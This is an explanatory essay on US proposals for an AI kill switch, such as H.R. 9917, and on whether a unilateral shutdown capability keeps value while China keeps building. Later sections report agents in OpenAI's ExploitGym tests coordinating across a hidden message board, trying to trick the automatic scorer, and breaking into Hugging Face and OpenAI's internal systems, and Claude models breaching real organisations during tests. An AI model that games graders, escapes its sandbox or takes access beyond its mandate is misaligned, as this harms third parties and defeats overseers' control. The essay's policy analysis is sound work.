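# Whether a national AI shutdown capability keeps its value when rival states keep building

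## What a unilateral shutdown capability is

A shutdown capability is the technical means, legal authority and organisation that let someone quickly stop an AI system or a whole class of AI work. Most newspapers and lawmakers call it a kill switch. The current American proposals date from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and two members of the House of Representatives introduced a shutdown bill two days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A senator and the governor of California then proposed their own plans.

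These plans are unilateral, meaning that one state would hold the shutdown power and use it without its rivals' agreement. Under such a law, the US government could order a company in San Francisco to switch off a model, but not a company in Beijing. This limit raises the question of what the power is worth while a rival state keeps building capable AI.

President Trump thinks China would gain most if the United States slowed down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he wrote in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had told the BBC in June that the industry has an accelerator and no brake, and that "you want the option" of braking, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. They could both be right, since Trump was objecting to slowing down and Clark was arguing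 only for the ability to do so.

Much of the debate treats holding a shutdown capability and using it as the same thing, but they have different drawbacks. Holding the capability takes engineering work and paperwork, and loses some trust. Using it means lost revenue, interrupted services and possibly lost time in a competition with other countries. A state can hold the capability for years without using it, so an argument that stopping would usually be a mistake does not show that being able to stop is a mistake. The separation isn't perfect, because some people react to the mere existence of a switch. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected to switches built into American chips partly on the ground that users at home and abroad would fear that Washington could turn off their computers, a drawback that exists even if the switches are never used.

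### Three scales and four dangers

The smallest kind of AI shutdown is a recall, in which a company or government stops a single model that is already running or on sale. A national halt stops the training of more capable models throughout one country. In a joint halt, rival states agree to stop together, and each needs a way to verify that the others have stopped.

The dangers also differ. A country's own system may cause an accident, or its operators may lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. People may also misuse the system, for instance to attack computer networks. The same things may happen with a rival's system. A rival may also gain a large and lasting advantage in power, which is a strategic loss for the country even if every system works as its makers intended.

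The table shows how the scales relate to the dangers. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

| Danger | Recall of one model | National halt | Joint halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident or loss of control in one's own system | Stops it, if it still runs on machines that someone under the state's law controls | Leaves running models alone; prevents more capable ones at home | Leaves running models alone; prevents more capable ones in every participating state |
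| Misuse of one's own system | Stops it by cutting off users; fails if people have already downloaded the weights | Affects future models only | Affects future models only |
| The same dangers from a rival's system | None, beyond blocking access to it at home | No direct effect | Prevents more capable rival models, if the rival complies |
| Strategic loss | Small effect, mostly lost sales and service | Can bring it about | Guards against it as far as verification works |

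The rival matters in the last two rows. If an American model starts attacking hospitals, switching it off helps whether or not a Chinese laboratory is training a better one. The argument that stopping is pointless while China continues therefore has little force against a recall, but considerable force against a national halt. The boundary between the two can blur, because a government that recalled every leading model for six months would have done something close to a national halt.

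How much a country would lose by halting AI development depends largely on its lead, the number of months by which its best models precede equally capable models elsewhere. If the halt is shorter than the lead, the country might stay ahead. The loss also depends on whether the country and its rival are in an arms race, in which each side builds up in response to the other and at the same pace. In an arms race, one side's pause might slow the other, but a rival that builds for its own reasons will carry on.

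Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and large training runs need a great many of them in one place, so a government can find and count compute much more easily than ideas. Most schemes for stopping AI work on a larger scale than a single product therefore start with compute.

### Where someone can stop a system

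Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, but AI has no single equivalent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible switches by the level at which they act, from hardware up to the software through which a model affects the world. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with technical control over the switch there. An owner need not be the company that developed the model.

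The lowest level is the chip. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) described an operating licence for AI chips, in which a security module lets the chip work only as long as it receives a periodically renewed key. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the keys, and would stop the chip by withholding one. One level up, the operator of a data centre, often a cloud company, can disconnect a single chip or cut the power to the building. Network operators can block one internet address or sever the connections among many. At the level of model access, the developer can close an account or withdraw the model from the programming interface that other companies' software uses to reach it. The last level is the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and turns its text into actions. Whoever runs the harness, often a customer of the developer, can block it.

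Each of these levels has mild and drastic options, and the drastic ones disrupt more than their target. Cutting the power to a data centre to stop one agent, for example, also stops everything else running there. The right response depends on the type of emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who uses a commercial model, whom the developer can lock out, with an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its operator noticing. Stopping the escaped agent may require using several switches at once, controlled by different owners. To give a sensible order, someone has to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls that switch and how to reach them, and how to confirm afterwards that it worked.

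Product kill switches act on models in operation. A national halt needs different tools because it has to reach models still in training, which may have no users to cut off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what a government would have to set up: capability levels that trigger a halt, such as a model's ability to replicate itself; limits on training compute; criteria for which data centres need oversight; and controls inside those data centres, including limits on the connections between chips. The kill-switch proposals of 2026 include little of this.

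### The American proposals

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 in the US Congress, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, if they meet two thresholds. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt, and the Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

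A company above both thresholds would have to maintain the ability to stop its model from answering requests, to cut off all users or selected ones, and to shut the model down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
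- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs, which the drafters define as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The department would work through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The intended measures escalate from slowing the model to disabling one capability, suspending the model, moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting the model down. The company carries out the order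 itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no shutdown button and no access to the company's servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights so that a shutdown can be reversed. Fines are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

In the terms of the table, this is a recall power. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened, and each order goes to one company. The power doesn't extend to stopping the country's training runs, or to most of the switch owners that CSET's analysis identifies. If an agent has copied itself onto other people's machines, the bill lets the Secretary command the company that sells the model, but not the cloud host, the network operator or the chip maker, unless one of those is also a qualifying seller.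 The definition of a covered company has no nationality test, so a Chinese firm with enough revenue from its model would be covered on paper. In practice, Washington could enforce an order against little more than the firm's American business.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports the exchange. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among recent proposals to require kill switches.

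Other bills come closer to a national halt. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI *development*, not just its product, if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would still act company by company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would seek a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, which they define as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance or could dominate humans. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both proposals.

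On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order does not mandate kill switches, although some headlines said it did. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. At the signing of the order, he said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to," as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

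According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the order directed the experts to consider having an independent organisation verify on an ongoing basis that the switch works. They were also to consider placing such verifiers inside the laboratories and adding loss-of-control incidents, like the Hugging Face attack, to those companies must report. The federal bill, H.R. 9917, instead has inspectors check compliance after an emergency order and schedules no test beforehand.

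In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the old Congress ended in January, and Broadband Breakfast quotes him as saying that "it can be done in a lame duck session". If that fails, the sponsors must reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where its prospects are mixed. Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will join the House leadership, but Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). California's plans also depend partly on federal law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits, but Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep the stricter state laws.

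### Objections to the design

Some critics accept that a company should be able to turn off its own product but still think these are bad laws. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay in the legal journal Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left unclear who decides, what gets shut down, and when a shutdown is justified. The first two criticisms seem overstated for H.R. 9917, which names the official and lists the actions. The third is fair. Software often pursues goals its developer did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success arguably does so, and on a literal reading of the bill, that is a loss-of-control scenario and grounds for an emergency order. The requirement that the order be proportionate is the safeguard against a shutdown over something so minor.

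The same definitions may also be too narrow. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, and the model involved was unreleased. The bill excludes structured testing and covers companies through the products they sell. The drafters define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which arguably rules out an agent inside another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might well conclude that the incident that prompted the bill falls outside it. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the newest and most capable systems would also be exempt for their first months on the market, because they would have no revenue from the previous year. The annual revision of the definitions could fix this.

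Senator Paul worried that Kennedy's bill was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay, and he has called the bill imperfect but necessary, as The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports. Lieu and Moran's thresholds address most of Paul's concern. A Reed Smith lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expected few companies to reach the $500 million threshold.

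Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about abuse. He told the magazine Reason that a government switch over any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* recalls that Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and abandoned it partly because of such fears. Lieu and Moran's bill does contain safeguards: consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress, a petition for reconsideration and review by a federal appeals court. Nearly all of them apply after the model has been shut down. A petition does not suspend the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. That makes sense in a real emergency, since a shutdown that waits for a court is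 of little use, but an administration that wanted to punish a company could do a lot of damage before a judge ruled. Still, a statute with stated triggers and an appeal looks better than what the government has already done without one. Lieu points out that the Commerce Department "awkwardly" invoked an export law in 2026 to keep Anthropic models off the market for a time.

Thierer also expects a government standard to create false assurance. He argues that companies would meet it and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. The supporters in the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, however, say that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut its system down at all. One of them adds that developers with good shutdown controls will "ship faster" and win riskier markets. Neither side offers data. Thierer's argument would be stronger if companies were visibly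 competing on shutdown today, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) offers some support by reporting that AI companies are already building emergency brakes without a mandate. A more serious reason for doubt, also in the article, is that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A legal duty to maintain a switch cannot settle that question, but a certificate might persuade officials that it had been settled. Regular independent tests like California's seem the best available remedy, though they can only cover evasions the testers have thought of.

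Last, Thierer observes that American law does not govern Chinese systems, and he fears that it will put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI to commercial drones, where by his account years of US approvals and paperwork let China take the market under more permissive rules. He is right about the first point, which limits every unilateral power. But the drone case is a poor guide to the disadvantage of *holding* a shutdown capability. American drone makers needed permission before they could fly, whereas H.R. 9917 lets a company release whatever it likes as long as it can turn it off. That burden is probably small for firms with half a billion dollars in sales from a model. The disadvantage could become large if a government used its power widely and for a long time.

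## The case that stopping alone hands the lead to a rival

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. The US government refused, mainly because of China. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

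Talk of losing a race runs together at least four arguments, which rest on different premises.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | A rival will build the same dangerous system somewhat later. The system will be just as dangerous in the rival's hands. | Stopping moves the danger without removing it. |
| Strategic loss | Advanced AI brings great and lasting power. A country that stops will fall behind a hostile rival. | Stopping gives that power to the rival. |
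| Lost influence | The leading developers work out how to make AI safe, and others follow them. The country considering a halt is more careful than its rival. | Stopping leaves safety to less careful people. |
| Relocation | Researchers, money and computing can move. Some places have weaker rules. | Stopping sends the work to places with less oversight. |

Trump, Johnson and Bessent mostly argue that stopping would bring strategic loss. Trump could hardly argue that a halt moves the danger abroad, because he calls the danger a hoax. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on domestic grounds, because he suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. The arguments from displacement and lost influence suit people who take the danger seriously and still oppose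 stopping. Opponents of a pause made both arguments, as well as the relocation argument, in 2023, when some researchers and activists wanted a moratorium on training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Whether the danger only moves

"China's not going to stop," Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If he is right, an American halt offers limited protection, because a model that escapes its operators in Shanghai can attack computers in Chicago.

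A delay may still be valuable. Suppose the United States leads China by eight months and halts for six. The dangerous system then arrives six months later than it would have, and an American company still builds it first. If the halt lasts two years, the system arrives eight months late and a Chinese company builds it first. Extending the halt beyond eight months therefore adds no further delay.

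The number of builders matters too. Suppose that the American and Chinese programmes each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 19%. An American halt cuts this to 10% if the Chinese risk stays the same. The halt would have to nearly double the Chinese risk to cancel the benefit. But if each programme has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the halt only reduces the combined risk from 99% to 90%. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for people who think disaster is almost certain, which may be why the most alarmed campaigners want China to stop as well.

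Bessent has also undermined the premise that China would carry on regardless. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee on 15 September that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that their makers train them on the outputs of American ones. He called this stealing. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American halt would slow them too, since they would have no newer American models to copy.

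### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

"It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told the same committee. One can agree and still doubt that a pause would be disastrous. The argument from strategic loss holds only if the American lead is so fragile that a halt would lose it, and a Chinese lead would be so durable that the United States could never win it back. If followers can catch up, falling behind would be bad, but the United States could later regain the lead.

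The two assumptions are compatible if there is some point after which rivals can no longer catch up with the leader. This might happen if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than anyone could copy them. A halt years before that point would do little harm to the leader's position, but a halt just before it could give a rival the lead permanently. A loss of control would probably also do the most damage around then, so both halting and continuing would be riskier.

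Slowing down gives up less of a lead than stopping. Amodei claims that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", though he was describing a speed limit that rivals would share. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that safety measures have significant drawbacks but thinks they are worth it.

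The officials accept some slowdowns. When he rejected a moratorium, Johnson said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Sacks told the laboratories that they needed nobody's permission. If every leading American company took this advice, the country would lose as much time as under a government order. The position makes more sense if the officials expect one or two companies to slow down while other American companies stay ahead of China. Bessent's reaction to a collective slowdown fits this reading. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he urged Congress to refuse the liability waiver he said the companies wanted in exchange for all slowing down.

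### Whether the leader makes AI safer

Engineers learn to make a technology safe partly by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Opponents of a pause in 2023 feared that a moratorium would cut this process short and leave safety researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Later events partly support them. GPT-4 was too weak to break out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so researchers confined to it could not have studied that behaviour directly. Still, a halt to training would leave researchers free to study every model that already exists. That would probably give them plenty to do for six months, but after several years the models they knew best might be obsolete.

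Long halts also create a problem when they end. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows only about 15% in six months but sixteenfold in ten years. Companies released from a ten-year halt could train much stronger models almost at once, with few intermediate models to learn from.

The weakest premise is that the United States is the more careful country. In November, Scott Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA*. His first claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese models may still be more dangerous on average, especially if their makers release them with fewer safeguards, but that claim needs evidence.

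A leading country also has to use its influence. Trump has rejected most of the rules that other countries might have copied, although he signed a non-binding agreement with technology companies on independent audits. More promisingly, Bessent said in November that he expected American and Chinese officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country that had stopped building such models years earlier would have less to offer in that exchange.

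### Whether the work would move abroad

If one country halted AI development, some developers might continue in secret, using computing power rented overseas. Some researchers would emigrate, and the least cautious would probably go first. Other governments might offer them subsidies, hoping to overtake the leading country during the halt.

America's controls on chip exports show how hard it is to contain AI work. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that chips were still leaking to China in significant numbers, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Hazine Bakanı*. He also wanted to limit remote access to data centres abroad, since a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies makes little sense if they can rent the same chips in a third country. A national halt would have a similar gap, because work could continue abroad. Washington could forbid American companies to train models overseas,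 but it would have less power over a foreign company that hired those companies' former employees.

However, relocation takes time because few countries have enough spare chips for a large training run, even though researchers can move in weeks. A company would probably wait out a two-month halt, but a permanent ban would give it a strong reason to leave. If it stayed, its investors would fund another company that left.

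### What remains against a recall or an unused switch

All four arguments concern a long national halt. They are much weaker against the recall of a single model, because the developer can keep training its successor and lose little of its lead. The developer's researchers can also keep studying the recalled model in a closed laboratory. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would still apply to a company that moved abroad, as long as it met the bill's thresholds and wanted American customers.

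Some of the argument from strategic loss still holds. American hospitals and banks may come to rely on a model to defend their networks, and recalling it during a Chinese cyberattack would help the attacker. The backup option in Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses this problem. Frequent recalls would also reduce the revenue that pays for new models.

A country loses no lead time by holding a shutdown capability it doesn't use. At the event where Guthrie rejected a moratorium, he also backed a kill switch, saying, "If it goes rogue, you can stop it." Lieu agreed with him on both points. Johnson has been less careful to distinguish a moratorium from a kill switch. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Two days later he supported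 independent auditors and transparency. Even Trump told a rally in October that superintelligence can become "too super" and needs watching, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI so that it doesn't become 'too super'*.

Some of the best-known objections to the switch, like Senator Paul's, do not concern China. Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring and said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown.

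A better argument against holding a switch is that its owner will come under pressure to use it. After a serious incident, voters would ask why the president hadn't used the switch to stop a dangerous model. Officials who feared the blame might order shutdowns too readily. Foreign governments could also demand a halt as a concession once they knew Washington could carry one out. This seems plausible, but how far the pressure could lead depends on the law. A recall power makes a national halt harder to order, and a government able to stop one model may also have less reason to stop them all. Refusing to build a switch wouldn't remove the pressure, since officials can stretch other laws, as they did against Anthropic.

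An adversary might trigger a shutdown by breaking into the shutdown system or by provoking an incident that leads the government to order one. For instance, a Chinese agency could secretly manipulate an American model into causing enough damage to qualify under the bill, so that the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a shutdown.

The risk of a break-in depends mainly on the design. H.R. 9917 creates no central button to attack, and a company could restart its model from the preserved weights. An attacker might gain hours or days by forcing a shutdown, which would matter most during a war or a large cyberattack. CNAS's chip licences carry a greater risk because an attacker who blocked the renewal of keys might stop many chips at once. Provocation is harder to prevent through engineering, so the government would need investigators who could quickly recognise outside interference, and the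 authority to stop one function of a model without stopping the rest.

### Whether anyone proposes stopping alone

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an argument in which a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral halt. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause," Alexander writes, and he cites three prominent advocates. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants major powers to declare themselves willing to halt, in large enough numbers that no country falls behind by agreeing. The AI researcher David Krueger proposes that company leaders agree to pause if the other companies do, and that the United States and China then make the same agreement with each other.

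Alexander is right that much of the political rhetoric doesn't address these proposals. Johnson and Trump were answering Amodei, who had asked for coordination among companies and negotiations with China. But Guthrie did address a global pause, saying it would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. Some opponents in 2023 went further and rejected even an enforceable global pause, because they feared the institutions needed to police it could become a permanent tyranny.

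Alexander says "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause and promises to criticise anyone who does. Sanders and Casar may be exceptions. Their planned US ban on superintelligence would bind American companies whether or not China passed a similar law. Sanders also wants a pause in developing advanced systems. He might prefer China to join, but an act of Congress cannot make it do so.

Alexander's reply accepts that stopping alone would be a bad idea, so the four arguments still apply to any halt that turns out to be unilateral. For example, if China signed an agreement but secretly kept training, the United States would be stopping alone without knowing it. Alexander's supporter acknowledges this danger and proposes mutual monitoring of data centres.

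A country might also stop alone in an emergency, before any agreement exists. If American officials discovered that several companies' new models shared a dangerous flaw, they might want to stop similar training runs across the country within days. They could ask China to do the same, but they would have to decide before China answered.

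## The case that a state must still be able to stop its own systems

Progress at a Chinese laboratory does not repair a faulty American model, and supporters of a shutdown capability build their case on this point. They argue that the most capable systems are the most likely to cause new kinds of harm, because they can do things no earlier system could and nobody has yet seen how they fail. Most of these systems run in the leading country, currently the United States. When one goes wrong, that country will probably suffer first, since the model runs on its computers and serves its hospitals and banks. Supporters also argue that a country has not really won a race if it cannot control the system it won with.

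A rival's progress can make a shutdown more damaging, because lost time matters more in a close competition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Alignment means that a system does what people intend. Even if Hegseth is right about military AI as a whole, a commander whose system was attacking friendly forces would still want to switch it off.

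### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) develop the idea that a state has not won the race to superintelligence if it cannot control what it builds. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme to build it, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, and argue that those assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

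One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could match or interfere with a gradual increase. The new technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state can dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. A government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.

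If both assumptions hold, a country that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong reason to attack. China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently, and might prefer to risk a limited strike on American data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger and find none of them convincing:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
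- The United States might hide its project, but China could probably detect one that large from its energy use, buildings and supply chains.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Better security against spies doesn't solve the problem either, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing American work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

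Loss of control is the danger most relevant to a shutdown capability. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they point out that a system able to overwhelm the world's strongest armies could also overwhelm the country that built it. They also argue that if AI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it is more likely, because a sudden leap in capability leaves little time to develop new methods of control and a race draws people and money away from that work.

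Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A government shutdown power is at best a partial answer to this danger, because it might restrain a company that controlled such a system but not a government that did.

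Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

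The payoffs are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous racing seems to the people in charge. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will then go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. Someone optimistic about control can therefore accept both assumptions and still want to race.

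The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who wants to stay ahead of China, because, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. It does apply to Bessent, if he was being literal when he said there is "no day after tomorrow" should China win.

Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement between rivals and don't argue that one country should stop alone. But their reasoning about loss of control supports having the *ability* to stop alone. The officials in the example have decided to race despite a 10% chance of disaster, so they should want a way to stop the project if they see that they are losing control of it.

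### Foreign attackers and American models

The case for a national shutdown capability doesn't depend on superintelligence. In September 2026, a scholar of international relations and technology argued in The Conversation that an unregulated American AI industry threatens the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. The essay, published in India by Business Standard as *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), notes that the United States still leads in advanced models, chips, computing power and investment.

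Hostile groups already use American models. Anthropic reported on 10 September that foreign actors, some based in China, Russia and Iran, had used its model Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence operations, and to support weapons development. Five of its case studies involved uses that could support biological weapons. Google found similar attempts to misuse its Gemini model.

The essay doesn't compare the two threats, so its claim about which is greater is a judgement. But the examples show that American and Chinese AI are not separate sources of danger. If a hacker in China uses Claude to attack an American hospital, Anthropic can close the account, however good Chinese models have become. The hacker may then switch to a Chinese model, so closing the account helps most while the American model is better.

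### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 provide more direct evidence, because AI agents attacked outside organisations while their own developers were testing them. The largest attack began during OpenAI's tests with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests on supposedly isolated machines, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

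METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

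According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

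OpenAI's report shows that the company had several opportunities to stop earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline and began repairs.
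- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, stop the evaluations and connect its agents to the attack.

OpenAI would almost certainly have prevented the attack if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them off, or had not resumed them on 7 July, because the agents involved came from runs that started after the tests resumed. Stopping on 11 July would have been harder but might still have limited the damage. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several groups of servers. Stopping on 19 July was too late to protect Hugging Face, where the attack had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it did help OpenAI regain control of its own network.

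OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it says the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not know how significant the message board was. No one has independently checked this account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

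The *AI Kill Switch Act* might not have helped. Even if it had been in force and had covered internal tests, and OpenAI had recognised a reportable incident on 27 June, the company would have had 15 days, until 12 July, to report it, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

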